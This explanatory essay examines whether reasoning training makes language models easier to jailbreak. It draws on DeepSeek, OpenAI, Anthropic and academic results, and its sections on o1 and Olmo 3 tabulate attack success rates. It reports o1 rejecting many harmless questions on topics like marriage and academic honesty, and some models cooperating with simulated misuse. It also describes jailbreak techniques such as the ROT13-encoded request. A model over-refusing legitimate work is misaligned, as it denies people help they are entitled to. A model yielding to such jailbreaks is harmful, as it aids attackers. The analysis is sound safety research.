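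TweakTown's *DeepSeek AI found to be stunningly vulnerable to jailbreaking* reports that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania achieved a 100% success rate on R1 with 50 HarmBench prompts. That fits the high rates in other tests of R1. But like CAISI's figure, it can't show whether reasoning training was responsible without a result for the same attack on V3.

The vulnerability persists in a later model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), from the safety research organization FAR.AI, found that the model refused every plain harmful request, but three simple jailbreaks succeeded 98–100% of the time.

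## OpenAI's reasoning models against GPT-4o

OpenAI's reasoning models are mostly harder to jailbreak than GPT-4o, whereas R1 did far worse than V3 in DeepSeek's own test. o1 therefore looks like a counterexample to the idea that reasoning training weakens a model's refusals, but comparing it with GPT-4o is at least partly a comparison of two kinds of safety training, because OpenAI trained o1, and not GPT-4o, to reason about its written safety rules.

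### OpenAI's results for o1

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (December 2024) describes the training method and reports that o1 "dramatically outperforms" GPT-4o on a range of internal and external safety tests. In the main chart, o1 does better than GPT-4o on both StrongREJECT, which tests resistance to jailbreaks, and XSTest, which tests for needless refusals of harmless requests. The jailbreak result would mean much less without XSTest, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect jailbreak score.

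OpenAI calls its StrongREJECT score "goodness@0.1", after the tenth of attack techniques that count for each request. Let $g_{ij}$ be the safety of the model's answer, from 0 to 1, when a tester combines harmful request $i$ with technique $j$, and let $W_i$ be the tenth of the techniques that work best on request $i$. With $N$ requests, the score is

$$\text{goodness@0.1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|W_i|}\sum_{j\in W_i} g_{ij}$$

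Differences in goodness@0.1 can be much larger or smaller than differences in average attack success rate (ASR). Suppose that, out of 20 techniques, two work against one model on every request and none work against another. The models' average ASRs are 10% and 0%, but their goodness@0.1 scores are 0 and 1, the largest difference possible. A third model, against which all 20 techniques worked on every request, would also score 0, although its average ASR would be 100%.

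The choice of attacks probably favored o1. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that people had designed these jailbreaks against models like GPT-4o, which lacked o1's kind of training. Nobody had yet had much time to develop attacks on o1's chain of thought, but he expected them to follow.

OpenAI's internal tests have a different weakness. According to the company's public page of safety evaluations, an automatic grader checks whether an answer is unsafe under OpenAI's own policy. o1 learned the text of OpenAI's policies during training, so its higher scores on these tests may partly reflect better knowledge of those policies rather than greater resistance to manipulation. This concern applies less to StrongREJECT and XSTest, which come from outside the company.

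### How deliberative alignment works

OpenAI blames two features of ordinary safety training for many successful jailbreaks. A chat model has to answer at once, with no chance to work through a tricky request. It also has to infer the rules from large numbers of labelled examples, because earlier methods used the written rules only to produce the labels. Deliberative alignment, the method OpenAI used for its o-series, changes both. The model learns the text of the rules and learns to reason about them before it answers. The training has five steps:

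1. OpenAI trains an o-style reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It takes prompts that raise safety issues, each with a category such as privacy or illicit behavior. It puts the rules for that category into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's message, and has the model answer. Because the rules are in the prompt, the chain of thought refers to them.
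3. A judge model that also has the rules scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.
4. OpenAI removes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining prompts, chains of thought and answers. The model has to reproduce reasoning about rules it can no longer see, so it learns their content as well as how to apply them.
5. In a final RL stage, the model answers safety prompts and the judge, again with access to the rules, scores the answers.

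Human annotators write none of the example answers. People are still involved in writing the rules and in checking the finished model.

OpenAI illustrates the result with a jailbreak in ROT13, a code that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. In the decoded message, the user asks how to take untraceable payments for a porn site so that the police can't find the owner. The user also tells o1 to answer in plain text without printing the decoded message. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the request, works through the policy on helping with wrongdoing, and concludes that the user is trying to trick it. It then refuses. Reasoning ability helps o1 recognize the trick, but it also makes the attack possible, because a model that couldn't decode the message couldn't answer it.

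In the last step, a language model scores how well each answer follows written rules about harm, so correct refusals earn reward directly. This is very different from the reward that made R1-Zero good at mathematics, which came from checking whether answers were correct. Guan, Joglekar, Wallace and colleagues (2024) call the last step "outcome-based" in the full *Deliberative Alignment* paper, but the outcome it rewards is safe behavior.

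Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* explains that OpenAI selects chains of thought for quality during fine-tuning but avoids grading them during RL, so the judge sees only part of what the model writes. The worry is that grading the reasoning would teach the model to write reasoning that looks good but does not reflect how it reaches its answers. By contrast, DeepSeek's harmlessness reward for R1 also covered the chain of thought.

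### Reasoning ability or safety training?

Deliberative alignment teaches a model the text of the safety rules and has it reason before answering, so comparing o1 with GPT-4o can't show which of the two accounts for the difference in jailbreak robustness. It would help to also test a reasoning model that wasn't taught the rules and a chat model that was.

Guan and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove part of a method to see what it contributes. They left safety data out of different training stages and found that it matters in both fine-tuning and RL. Fine-tuning on reasoning about the rules gives the model a strong initial tendency towards safe reasoning, which RL then refines. If reasoning ability were enough by itself, a model that already reasoned well would have gained little from the safety data in either stage, so the results count against the simple claim that a model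 becomes robust by learning to reason. The ablations don't show how much the same data would have helped a model that answers immediately.

*Don't Command, Cultivate* (2024), which a second group of researchers first released about three weeks before OpenAI's paper, studied what it calls System-2 alignment, after the psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thinking. It used prompts, supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to make conventional chat models analyze requests carefully before answering, and reports that this made them safer. Some of the benefit is thus available without the heavy training on mathematics and code that produces a reasoning model. But these models still did some thinking before answering, so this experiment doesn't separate the effect of the rules from that of the thinking either.

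Robustness also depends on what the safety training contains. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) starts from deliberative alignment and adds example cases (the "precedents") to the lists of rules (the "statutes"). The method, CADA, improved safety while preserving scores on general benchmarks such as MMLU. The proposed explanation is that cases capture how a decision depends on context better than a code-like list of rules can. This suggests that some of o1's robustness depends on how good OpenAI's rules and examples were.

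Some evidence also suggests that the training leaves older behavior in place. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) studied the method in open models and attributed the remaining unsafe behavior to the base model. If this is right, a model can learn to reason about safety rules and still occasionally give the answer it would have given before the training.

### DeepSeek's test of o1 and GPT-4o

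DeepSeek made the most useful outside comparison of o1 and GPT-4o, running both through the test it used for R1 and V3, with the same questions, jailbreak templates and judge. The safe share is again 100% minus the other two shares.

| | Unsafe | Rejected | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain question | 22.0% | 17.1% | 60.9% |
| o1, plain question | 9.0% | 50.4% | 40.6% |
| GPT-4o, with jailbreak | 30.4% | 57.3% | 12.3% |
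| o1, with jailbreak | 12.1% | 79.8% | 8.1% |

o1 gave far fewer unsafe answers than GPT-4o, with or without a jailbreak. The judge was a later version of GPT-4o, and if it was lenient towards answers in its own style, that would have helped GPT-4o and made o1's lead look smaller than it is.

Jailbreaks raised the unsafe rate by similar proportions for both models, by a factor of 1.34 for o1 and 1.38 for GPT-4o. In percentage points, the increase was smaller for o1 (3.1, against 8.4 for GPT-4o) because o1 started from a lower rate. GPT-4o gave about 2.4 times as many unsafe answers as o1 to plain questions and about 2.5 times as many under attack. The data therefore fit o1 being more cautious in general at least as well as they fit it having special protection against jailbreaks. By contrast, the gap between R1 and V3 widened under attack, with R1's unsafe rate going from 1.4 times V3's on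 plain questions to 2.4 times V3's.

Most of o1's advantage comes from rejecting more prompts. Under attack, o1 gave a substantive answer, safe or unsafe, to only 20.2% of prompts, compared with 42.7% for GPT-4o. The unsafe share of those substantive answers is

$$\text{o1: } \frac{12.1}{20.2} \approx 60\% \qquad\qquad \text{GPT-4o: } \frac{30.4}{42.7} \approx 71\%$$

When o1 answered a jailbreak prompt instead of rejecting it, the answer was usually unsafe. If o1 had answered as many prompts as GPT-4o did, and 60% of its answers had still been unsafe, its overall unsafe rate would have been about 26% instead of 12%, close to GPT-4o's 30%. This estimate is rough, because the prompts that o1 rejected may differ from the ones it answered, but it suggests that much of o1's advantage over GPT-4o came from rejecting more prompts.

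It is unclear what produced o1's rejections. DeepSeek presumes that OpenAI has a strict filter around o1, and concludes that reasoning models rely more heavily on filters than chat models do. It tested R1 with the filter on and off and found that nearly all the rejections under attack came from the filter, but it had no unfiltered version of o1 to test. The rejections could also be o1's own, because OpenAI trained it to refuse some requests with only a short apology. O1's answer to the ROT13 request ends this way, and DeepSeek's judge would presumably have put such an answer in the same class as a blocked message.

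OpenAI's filters may have contributed to o1's 12.1%, so it is fairer to compare that figure with the 4.3% for R1 behind DeepSeek's filter than with the figure for R1 without it. Neither the 12.1% nor the 4.3% is a good measure of how well the underlying model resists attack.

### Did o1 refuse too much?

DeepSeek's results are also hard to square with OpenAI's claim that o1 refuses fewer harmless requests than GPT-4o. o1 rejected half of DeepSeek's plain questions. Some of the questions were requests for help with crimes, where a rejection is fine, but the pattern extends to milder subjects:

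| Plain questions about | GPT-4o unsafe | GPT-4o rejected | o1 unsafe | o1 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 19.1% | 6.2% | 7.2% | 37.8% |
| Illegal behavior | 22.5% | 28.4% | 12.3% | 54.8% |
| Harm to people | 28.0% | 19.5% | 5.0% | 73.5% |
| Moral and ethical issues | 18.8% | 4.4% | 8.8% | 34.4% |

The last row covers topics such as marriage, family duties and academic honesty. GPT-4o gave safe, substantive answers to about 77% of these questions and o1 to about 57%. So o1 avoided some unsafe answers but also rejected many questions that GPT-4o could answer safely.

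That doesn't directly contradict OpenAI's result, because DeepSeek wrote its questions to probe for unsafe answers, while OpenAI used XSTest to count refusals of clearly harmless requests. *DeepSeek-R1* also lists XSTest scores from HELM, an independent evaluation platform, where o1 scored 97.0 and GPT-4o scored 97.3. These scores may hide a difference between the models, since XSTest includes both harmful and harmless requests. Still, OpenAI's finding that o1 reduced both unsafe answers and refusals of harmless requests has rather weak support outside the company.

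The same list has results for ordinary safety benchmarks, mostly without jailbreaks, where higher scores are better. o1 scores 84.0 on HarmBench against GPT-4o's 72.7, but 86.2 against 90.6 on Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that a model should decline. On the other four benchmarks, the two models are within about two points. o1's lead over GPT-4o on direct requests therefore depends a good deal on which questions the tester picks, as does R1's gap with V3.

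### The joint evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models. According to ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* (2025), the companies relaxed some of their safety filters for the tests. The results should therefore reflect the models themselves more closely than DeepSeek's figures for o1 do.

OpenAI ran a second version of the StrongREJECT jailbreak benchmark, and heise online's *Jailbreak or drug lab?* reports that o3 and o4-mini, two successors to o1, scored best. They beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which ETCentric also counts among the reasoning models that resisted jailbreaks. GPT-4.1, a chat model OpenAI released after GPT-4o, was susceptible. Because weaker filters were in place, these results are decent evidence that the o-series models' own refusals hold up better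 than those of OpenAI's chat models.

o4-mini was among the best models at resisting standard jailbreaks, but in Anthropic's tests it was among the worse ones when a simulated user wanted help with something harmful. VentureBeat reports that o3 came out better aligned than Claude Opus 4 in these tests, while o4-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often looked more worrying than either Claude model tested and were willing to cooperate with human misuse.

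One possible reason is that StrongREJECT resembles the o-series' safety training, which consists largely of prompts that require a decision about the rules. When the model has a task to carry out in a longer scenario, it may never consider the rules. Model size may also matter, since o4-mini is a small model and o3 did not have the same problem. A reasoning model can therefore share GPT-4o's vulnerability to misuse even when it is much harder to jailbreak in the usual sense.

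Reasoning did not always help in the tests for scheming, which check whether a model will deceive people to reach a goal. Those tests measure what a model does under pressure or temptation, so they are only loosely related to jailbreaks.

### Safety training after o1

OpenAI has since documented a case in which o3 failed to apply its rules. A user asked for the electrical specifications needed to set off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance, phrased as a dry engineering problem. o3 treated it as a calculation and answered in full. When the user asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious words, o3 applied the weapons policy and refused. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, attribute the failure to the focus on the user's apparent intent. A model trained to decide whether a request is malicious can miss the danger when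 the request doesn't sound malicious, and many jailbreaks are designed to make harmful requests sound harmless.

For GPT-5, OpenAI kept the two stages of deliberative alignment but changed what they reward. The focus moves from the user's apparent intent to the safety of the answer itself, and the model should give as much help as safety allows. Intent still matters when it is plain. If a user announces a wish to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information that the policy would otherwise allow. Two reward models score each answer from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness ($h$) and one for safety ($s$), and the reward is their product:

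$$r = h \cdot s$$

A detailed bomb recipe might have $h = 0.9$ and $s = 0$, so it scores 0. A bare refusal, which is safe but unhelpful, might have $h = 0.2$ and $s = 1$, so it scores 0.2. A refusal that gives reasons and suggests a safe alternative might score 0.6. Under DeepSeek's scheme, a judge could well class the bare refusal as "rejected" and the fuller one as "safe". A change in refusal style could then greatly change the rejection rate without making the model any easier or harder to exploit.

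Yuan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment, which is more informative than a comparison of released models. They trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, and tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. The version with the new training was safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and about as safe on openly malicious ones. Its safe answers to malicious prompts also scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Both versions were reasoning models, so the difference came from the new training's reward for good refusals, not from reasoning. The prompts were not designed as jailbreaks, but dual-use prompts pose a similar problem because the harmful purpose isn't visible.

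A comparison of o3 with the reasoning version of GPT-5 showed broadly the same pattern, though the two models differ in many other ways.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, compares the new model with GPT-5.6 Sol instead of GPT-4o. It describes Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks, including over long interactions, and less likely to refuse harmless requests. On a set of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol 59%, so almost five times as many requests got past Sol's refusals as Astra's.

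Both Astra and Sol write a chain of thought, and OpenAI credits the improvement to new techniques for robustness training. Robustness can evidently improve a lot from one reasoning model to the next. Sol's result also supports Mowshowitz's warning about o1's early scores. Sol came several generations after o1 and had far more safety training, yet it failed to refuse two in five requests on a demanding set of attacks. But the test isn't comparable with StrongREJECT or DeepSeek's templates, so the figures don't mean that Sol was less robust than o1.

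### Broader comparisons across developers

*Phare LLM benchmark V2*, from the AI testing company Giskard, reports that improved reasoning doesn't necessarily come with better security, safety or robustness. The benchmark has a section on jailbreaks and covers reasoning and non-reasoning models from many companies, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Its finding is what one would expect if robustness depends mainly on each developer's safety training. But the models differ in so many ways that the benchmark can't rule out that reasoning makes a given model more robust.

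The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on December 1, 2026. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes the index as a score built from five evaluations, including one of the company's own that tests whether models still refuse harmful requests when common adversarial techniques are used. The score combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it complies with harmless ones, and gives refusals more weight. It covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as child abuse and chemical weapons.

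The headline scores compare different models, so they don't isolate the effect of reasoning. To measure that effect, a tester would have to run the same model with and without reasoning and compare the results on the adversarial part alone, because the overall score could stay the same if reasoning made the model refuse more of everything. The index's method would suit this test for open-weight models, which Artificial Analysis runs locally without safety classifiers. It tests closed models through their developers' services, where a filter could block the same prompts in both settings and hide any effect of reasoning.

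Filters can also distort the scores. One of the five evaluations is based on FORTRESS, a benchmark from Scale. On its own leaderboard, Scale Labs gives a blocked harmful prompt a harm score of zero but doesn't count a blocked harmless prompt as a refusal. A filter that blocks too much therefore improves a model's safety score there without lowering its measured usefulness. If the index follows the same rule, filters give closed models an advantage on this evaluation regardless of how the models reason.

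## What outcome-based reinforcement learning does on its own

Comparing R1 with V3, or o1 with GPT-4o, can't isolate the effect of outcome-based RL. A cleaner test is to train one model with rewards only for correct answers and give it the same harmful requests before and after. In the few tests that come close to this, RL usually raised or lowered the rate of harmful answers by a few percentage points. SFT on reasoning traces raised it far more.

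### A before-and-after test on Qwen models

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared eight fine-tuned models with the Qwen2.5 models they started from. Six were trained with outcome-based RL on mathematics or code. The other two, OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B, were trained with SFT on worked reasoning.

The researchers gave every model 1,418 harmful requests from five collections. The largest, BeaverTails, supplied 1,000 requests of many kinds. The rest were 178 requests for hate speech, 100 about physical safety, 100 general harmful questions and 40 on polarizing topics such as immigration. HarmBench's classifier labeled each answer as harmful or not, and a second, smaller model scored it from 0 (safe) to 4 (most harmful).

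On average, the rate of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after RL (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 4.1) and rose by 24.8 points after SFT. On the second judge's scale, the changes were −0.019 after RL and +0.828 after SFT.

Cho and colleagues also publish rates for each model and collection, which are less reassuring than the averages. The table pools the five collections, weighting each by its number of requests. GRPO is the RL method that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, and REINFORCE++ is an alternative to it. The changes are calculated from unrounded rates.

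| Starting model | Further training | Harmful before | Harmful after | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | RL, mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | RL, mathematics (GRPO) | 59.8% | 51.0% | −8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | RL, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% | 39.4% | −20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (chat) | RL, code | 14.5% | 15.2% | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (chat) | RL, mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% | +2.3 |
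| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (chat) | RL, mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% | +4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (chat) | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% | +15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (chat) | SFT (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% | +34.3 |

The six RL changes average −3.3 points and the two SFT changes average +24.8. These averages almost exactly match the published figures, so Cho and colleagues probably pooled their data the same way.

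All of the average improvement after RL comes from the two models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialized for mathematics. The other four got worse, by 2.4 points on average. Even the improvement in the Math-7B models is doubtful. After REINFORCE++ training, the model's harmful rate on BeaverTails fell from 62.6% to 38.0%, but the second judge's average score fell only slightly, from 2.90 to 2.76. HarmBench's classifier doesn't count vague or very short answers as harmful, so the model may have become less useful to an attacker without becoming more inclined to refuse.

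The three runs that began with a chat model matter most for the widening hypothesis, because chat models already refuse many harmful requests and training could weaken that. Harmful answers rose in all three. One increase, of 0.6 percentage points, could easily be chance, and another, of 2.3 points, is borderline. The 32B model clearly got worse on BeaverTails, where its rate of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 15.7%. The second judge's average score also rose, from 1.09 to 1.35. On the four smaller collections, the 32B model hardly changed.

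Cho and colleagues tested whether harm had increased and found no evidence of an increase in the pooled data (p = 0.971 for the scores and 1.000 for the rates). To show that nothing changed, they would have needed an equivalence test, which checks whether a change is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. The confidence interval for the rates does rule out an increase in the average, but that average combines base models and chat models, so it is of little use for judging what happens to a chat model's refusals.

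The contrast with SFT is much larger and harder to dismiss, but the two SFT models also changed far more in ability. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the 32B chat model scored 13.3% and the RL version 16.7%, a difference of one problem. OpenThinker scored 60.0% and s1.1 scored 53.3%. The RL run had little effect on the model's mathematics, so its small effect on refusals is less surprising. A fairer comparison would train one copy with RL and another with SFT until both reached the same score, then compare their refusals.

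### Why rewarding correct answers might leave safety alone

Cho and colleagues also offer a theory in which the model produces each answer by taking a "path" $r$, a broad pattern of reasoning, from a finite set. For a given prompt, let $p(r)$ be the probability that the starting model takes path $r$, $g(r)$ the probability that this path gives a correct answer, and $s(r)$ the probability that it gives a safe one. They assume that training changes how often the model takes each path but not how accurate or safe the path is.

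RL then looks for new probabilities $q(r)$ that make the following as large as possible:

$$\sum_r q(r)\,g(r) \;-\; \beta \sum_r q(r)\log\frac{q(r)}{p(r)}$$

The first sum is the average success rate. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty for that movement.

The probabilities must add up to 1, so finding the maximum takes a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives this short version of the derivation. Setting the derivative with respect to each $q(r)$ to zero yields

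$$g(r) - \beta\left(\log\frac{q(r)}{p(r)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $q(r)$ and collecting everything that doesn't depend on $r$ into a constant $Z$ gives the best possible policy:

$$q^*(r) = \frac{p(r)\,e^{g(r)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_r p(r)\,e^{g(r)/\beta}$$

So RL multiplies the probability of each path by $e^{g(r)/\beta}$ and then rescales. This maximum is unique because the original expression equals $\beta \log Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $q$ from $q^*$, which is zero only when $q = q^*$. Physicists knew this result as the Boltzmann distribution long before language models existed, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

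The effect on safety follows in two steps. Write $w(r) = e^{g(r)/\beta}$ for the weight of a path, and let $E$ stand for an average over the starting model's paths. The starting model's safety is $E[s]$. After training it is

$$\sum_r q^*(r)\,s(r) = \frac{E[s\,w]}{E[w]} = \frac{E[s]\,E[w] + \text{Cov}(s,w)}{E[w]}$$

where the second step uses the definition of covariance. Subtracting $E[s]$ leaves

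$$\text{change in safety} = \frac{\text{Cov}(s,w)}{E[w]}$$

Safety therefore rises if the more successful paths tend to be safer, and falls if they tend to be less safe. If success and safety are unrelated, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same. Cho and colleagues suggest that this last case is typical of well-designed rewards for mathematics and code.

Success and safety are related on some training tasks. If a task asked for working malware and the reward came from running the code, every refusal would fail, so the covariance between success and safety would be negative. On ordinary mathematics problems, almost every answer is safe, so safety barely varies and the covariance is close to zero.

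### The formula applied to personas

The same formula can be applied to personas, purely as an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a model is equally likely to tackle a mathematics problem as a careful tutor, who is right 90% of the time, or as a careless show-off, who is right 60% of the time. RL multiplies the odds of the tutor by

$$e^{(0.9-0.6)/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, this is $e^3 \approx 20$, so the tutor ends up with about 95% of the probability and the show-off with 5%. With $\beta = 1$, it is $e^{0.3} \approx 1.35$, and the split is 57% to 43%.

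Suppose that the tutor refuses 90% of harmful requests and the show-off 50%, and that the new mix of personas carries over to those requests. With $\beta = 0.1$, the refusal rate rises from 70% to 88%. If the show-off refuses 90% and the tutor 50%, it falls from 70% to 52%. The mathematics therefore supports neither the narrowing nor the widening hypothesis here. A reward for correct answers favors whichever persona gets more answers right, which may or may not be the more cautious one.

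How strongly RL favors the tutor depends on the success gap divided by $\beta$ and on the form of the penalty. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which studies how this kind of RL collapses onto a single strategy, includes a result for a penalty that measures the divergence in the other direction. Under that penalty, moving the tutor from 50% to 95% would require a success gap of about ten times $\beta$, compared with about three times under the usual one. Either penalty only slows the collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward.

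Even a complete collapse on mathematics problems would not necessarily narrow a model's range of personas, because RL works on what the model writes during training, and many personas never appear in its answers to those problems. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) showed how much this matters by rewarding models for producing a particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which already produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time, learned to do so after about 40 steps without progress, while Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 0.5%, never learned.

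Their experiment was about rewarding rare behavior, but something similar should hold for suppressing it. If the model almost never uses a villain's voice when attempting mathematics, that voice receives almost no low scores, so RL does little directly to make it less likely. A prompt that asks for the villain might then work as well as before. The shift from 50–50 to 95–5 is a change in which persona appears by default, which is separate from persona range, the set of personas a prompt can still bring out.

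### A penalty too small to guarantee anything

Cho and colleagues used a far smaller $\beta$ than the one in the illustration, 0.0001 for their 7B models and 0.001 for the 32B one. With $\beta = 0.0001$, a path that succeeds just 0.1 percentage points more often than another gains a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The best possible policy would put nearly all its probability on the single most successful path. They stopped training early, so their models presumably never got near that policy, and the formula doesn't describe them well.

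It also weakens the study's fallback guarantee. For cases where success and safety are related, Cho and colleagues prove that the change in safety can't exceed

$$\sqrt{\chi^2} = \sqrt{\sum_r p(r)\left(\frac{q^*(r)}{p(r)} - 1\right)^2}$$

In the example of the tutor and the show-off, this limit is about 15 percentage points when $\beta = 1$ and about 91 points when $\beta = 0.1$. At the values used in training it is 100 points, which rules nothing out, because safety can't change by more than that anyway. More generally, if RL makes the model always take one path, the limit is $\sqrt{1/p - 1}$, where $p$ is the probability that the starting model took that path. If $p$ is one half or less, the limit is at least 100 points and again rules nothing out.

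The guarantee would be no better for R1-Zero. DeepSeek also used a penalty of 0.001, and it replaced the reference model every 400 steps. After each replacement, the penalty no longer counted earlier drift. If every stretch of 400 steps reached its best policy, the 26 stretches in R1-Zero's training would multiply the odds of a path by $e^{26\,g(r)/\beta}$ rather than $e^{g(r)/\beta}$.

### Prompts unlike the training tasks

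The more basic limitation is that the formula applies to each prompt separately. It gives the best way to answer a mathematics problem from the training set. Responses to a request for bomb-making instructions were not scored in training, so there is no $g(r)$ to put into the formula.

Cho and colleagues deal with this by treating the reward as zero outside the trained tasks. All paths then get the same weight, and the formula predicts no change. But that prediction holds only if the penalty also keeps the model's behavior on harmful requests from changing, and training applies the penalty only to what the model writes in response to training prompts. A model that solved mathematics problems perfectly would score the same whether it answered every harmful request or refused them all. Its actual behavior on those requests depends on how training on one kind of prompt affects its responses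 to others, since the model uses the same weights for all of them.

Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning has little effect outside the training task when the reward is for correctness. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, on mathematics prompts and then tested it on open-ended chat. When the reward was for correct answers, its score on Arena-Hard, a test of chat quality, went from 26.0 to 27.2. When a reward model scored the answers to the same prompts, it rose to 31.4. Training on mathematics can therefore affect ordinary conversation, but the effect was larger when the reward was for general answer quality. Arena-Hard doesn't measure safety, so these results are only indirect evidence about refusals.

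Clay and colleagues add that the range of training prompts matters. With random rewards, training on a broad mix of prompts made models' output less predictable and eroded their abilities, while training on a narrow set of mathematics problems could even help. Results from a model trained only on school mathematics, such as Cho and colleagues', may therefore not hold for models trained with RL on many tasks.

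### R1-Zero and its open relatives

R1-Zero would be the obvious model to test, since DeepSeek applied only outcome-based RL to its base model. However, published safety results for it are hard to find, and DeepSeek's own jailbreak comparison leaves it out. The closest substitutes are the five "RL-Zero" models in Olmo 3, a family of open models that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released along with versions from each stage of training. Each RL-Zero model starts from the 7B base model and, like R1-Zero, skips SFT. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), their RL ran for 2,000 steps with 32 prompts per step.

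*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested all five and the base model on direct harmful requests from two benchmarks, 436 from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the final answers.

| RL training | Unsafe, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Mathematics | 35.1% | 39.2% |
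| Code | 25.7% | 32.8% |
| Following precise instructions | 10.3% | 13.9% |
| General requests | 55.7% | 59.3% |
| A mix of these | 20.2% | 25.8% |

The mathematics model is the most similar to R1-Zero. Its unsafe rate is about 4 points lower than the base model's on one benchmark and about 4 points higher on the other, and neither difference is clearly more than chance. This fits the 2.6-point rise that Cho and colleagues found for Qwen2.5-7B, the ordinary base model.

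The other models show that the training task can matter a great deal. RL on general requests raised the unsafe rate by 17 points on SORRY-Bench and 24 on AILuminate. These requests have no checkable answer, and Ai2 uses a language model to judge the responses on qualities like helpfulness and relevance. A model rewarded for being helpful, with nothing to teach it when to refuse, could easily learn to help with everything. The reward for mathematics doesn't create this pressure, because solving equations doesn't teach a model how to treat people's requests.

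The sharp drop in the unsafe rate for models trained on instruction-following is harder to explain. These models were trained to meet exact requirements, such as format and length, and may have learned to satisfy the form of a harmful request while giving little of its substance. An unsafe rate can also fall because a model answers badly.

Any differences from the base model may partly reflect the prompt format, because Latif and colleagues gave the base model each request as raw text to continue and gave the RL-Zero models the same requests in a chat format. Like V3-Base, the Olmo base model had also seen some assistant-style text before RL, because Ai2 included reasoning traces in an earlier phase of training. And because RL started from a base model, as it did for R1-Zero, these tests can't show whether RL would weaken a finished assistant's refusals.

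### Olmo 3 under jailbreaks

Cho and colleagues and Latif and colleagues both tested the RL-Zero models with direct requests. Cho and colleagues did begin every answer with a phrase that invites step-by-step thinking and left out the usual chat format, which may have weakened the chat models' refusals a little, but neither team tried to trick the models. A model can keep refusing direct requests and still become easier to jailbreak, as R1's results in DeepSeek's test show.

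Ai2's report on *Olmo 3* partly fills this gap. At each size, Ai2 makes a reasoning model, Think, and a chat model, Instruct. Both go through SFT, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally RL. Ai2 ran the same jailbreak tests after every stage and averaged three runs. The table shows the ASR immediately before and after the RL stage, converted from Ai2's safety scores. The HarmBench row mostly covers direct requests.

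| Test | Think 7B | Think 32B | Instruct 7B | Instruct 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoAnythingNow | 80.4 → 76.6% | 84.4 → 79.8% | 17.1 → 24.8% | 15.1 → 14.8% |
| WildJailbreak | 72.5 → 61.0% | 82.5 → 74.4% | 27.5 → 30.9% | 48.5 → 39.5% |
| JailbreakTrigger | 34.8 → 28.0% | 30.4 → 26.7% | 14.8 → 20.8% | 14.0 → 14.7% |
| HarmBench | 27.3 → 24.6% | 30.3 → 26.5% | 5.7 → 5.1% | 6.1 → 4.0% |

RL made both Think models somewhat harder to jailbreak on every test. It made the 7B Instruct model easier to jailbreak on all three jailbreak tests, though not on HarmBench. The 32B Instruct model improved on WildJailbreak and otherwise stayed about the same. So RL does not always weaken refusals or always strengthen them.

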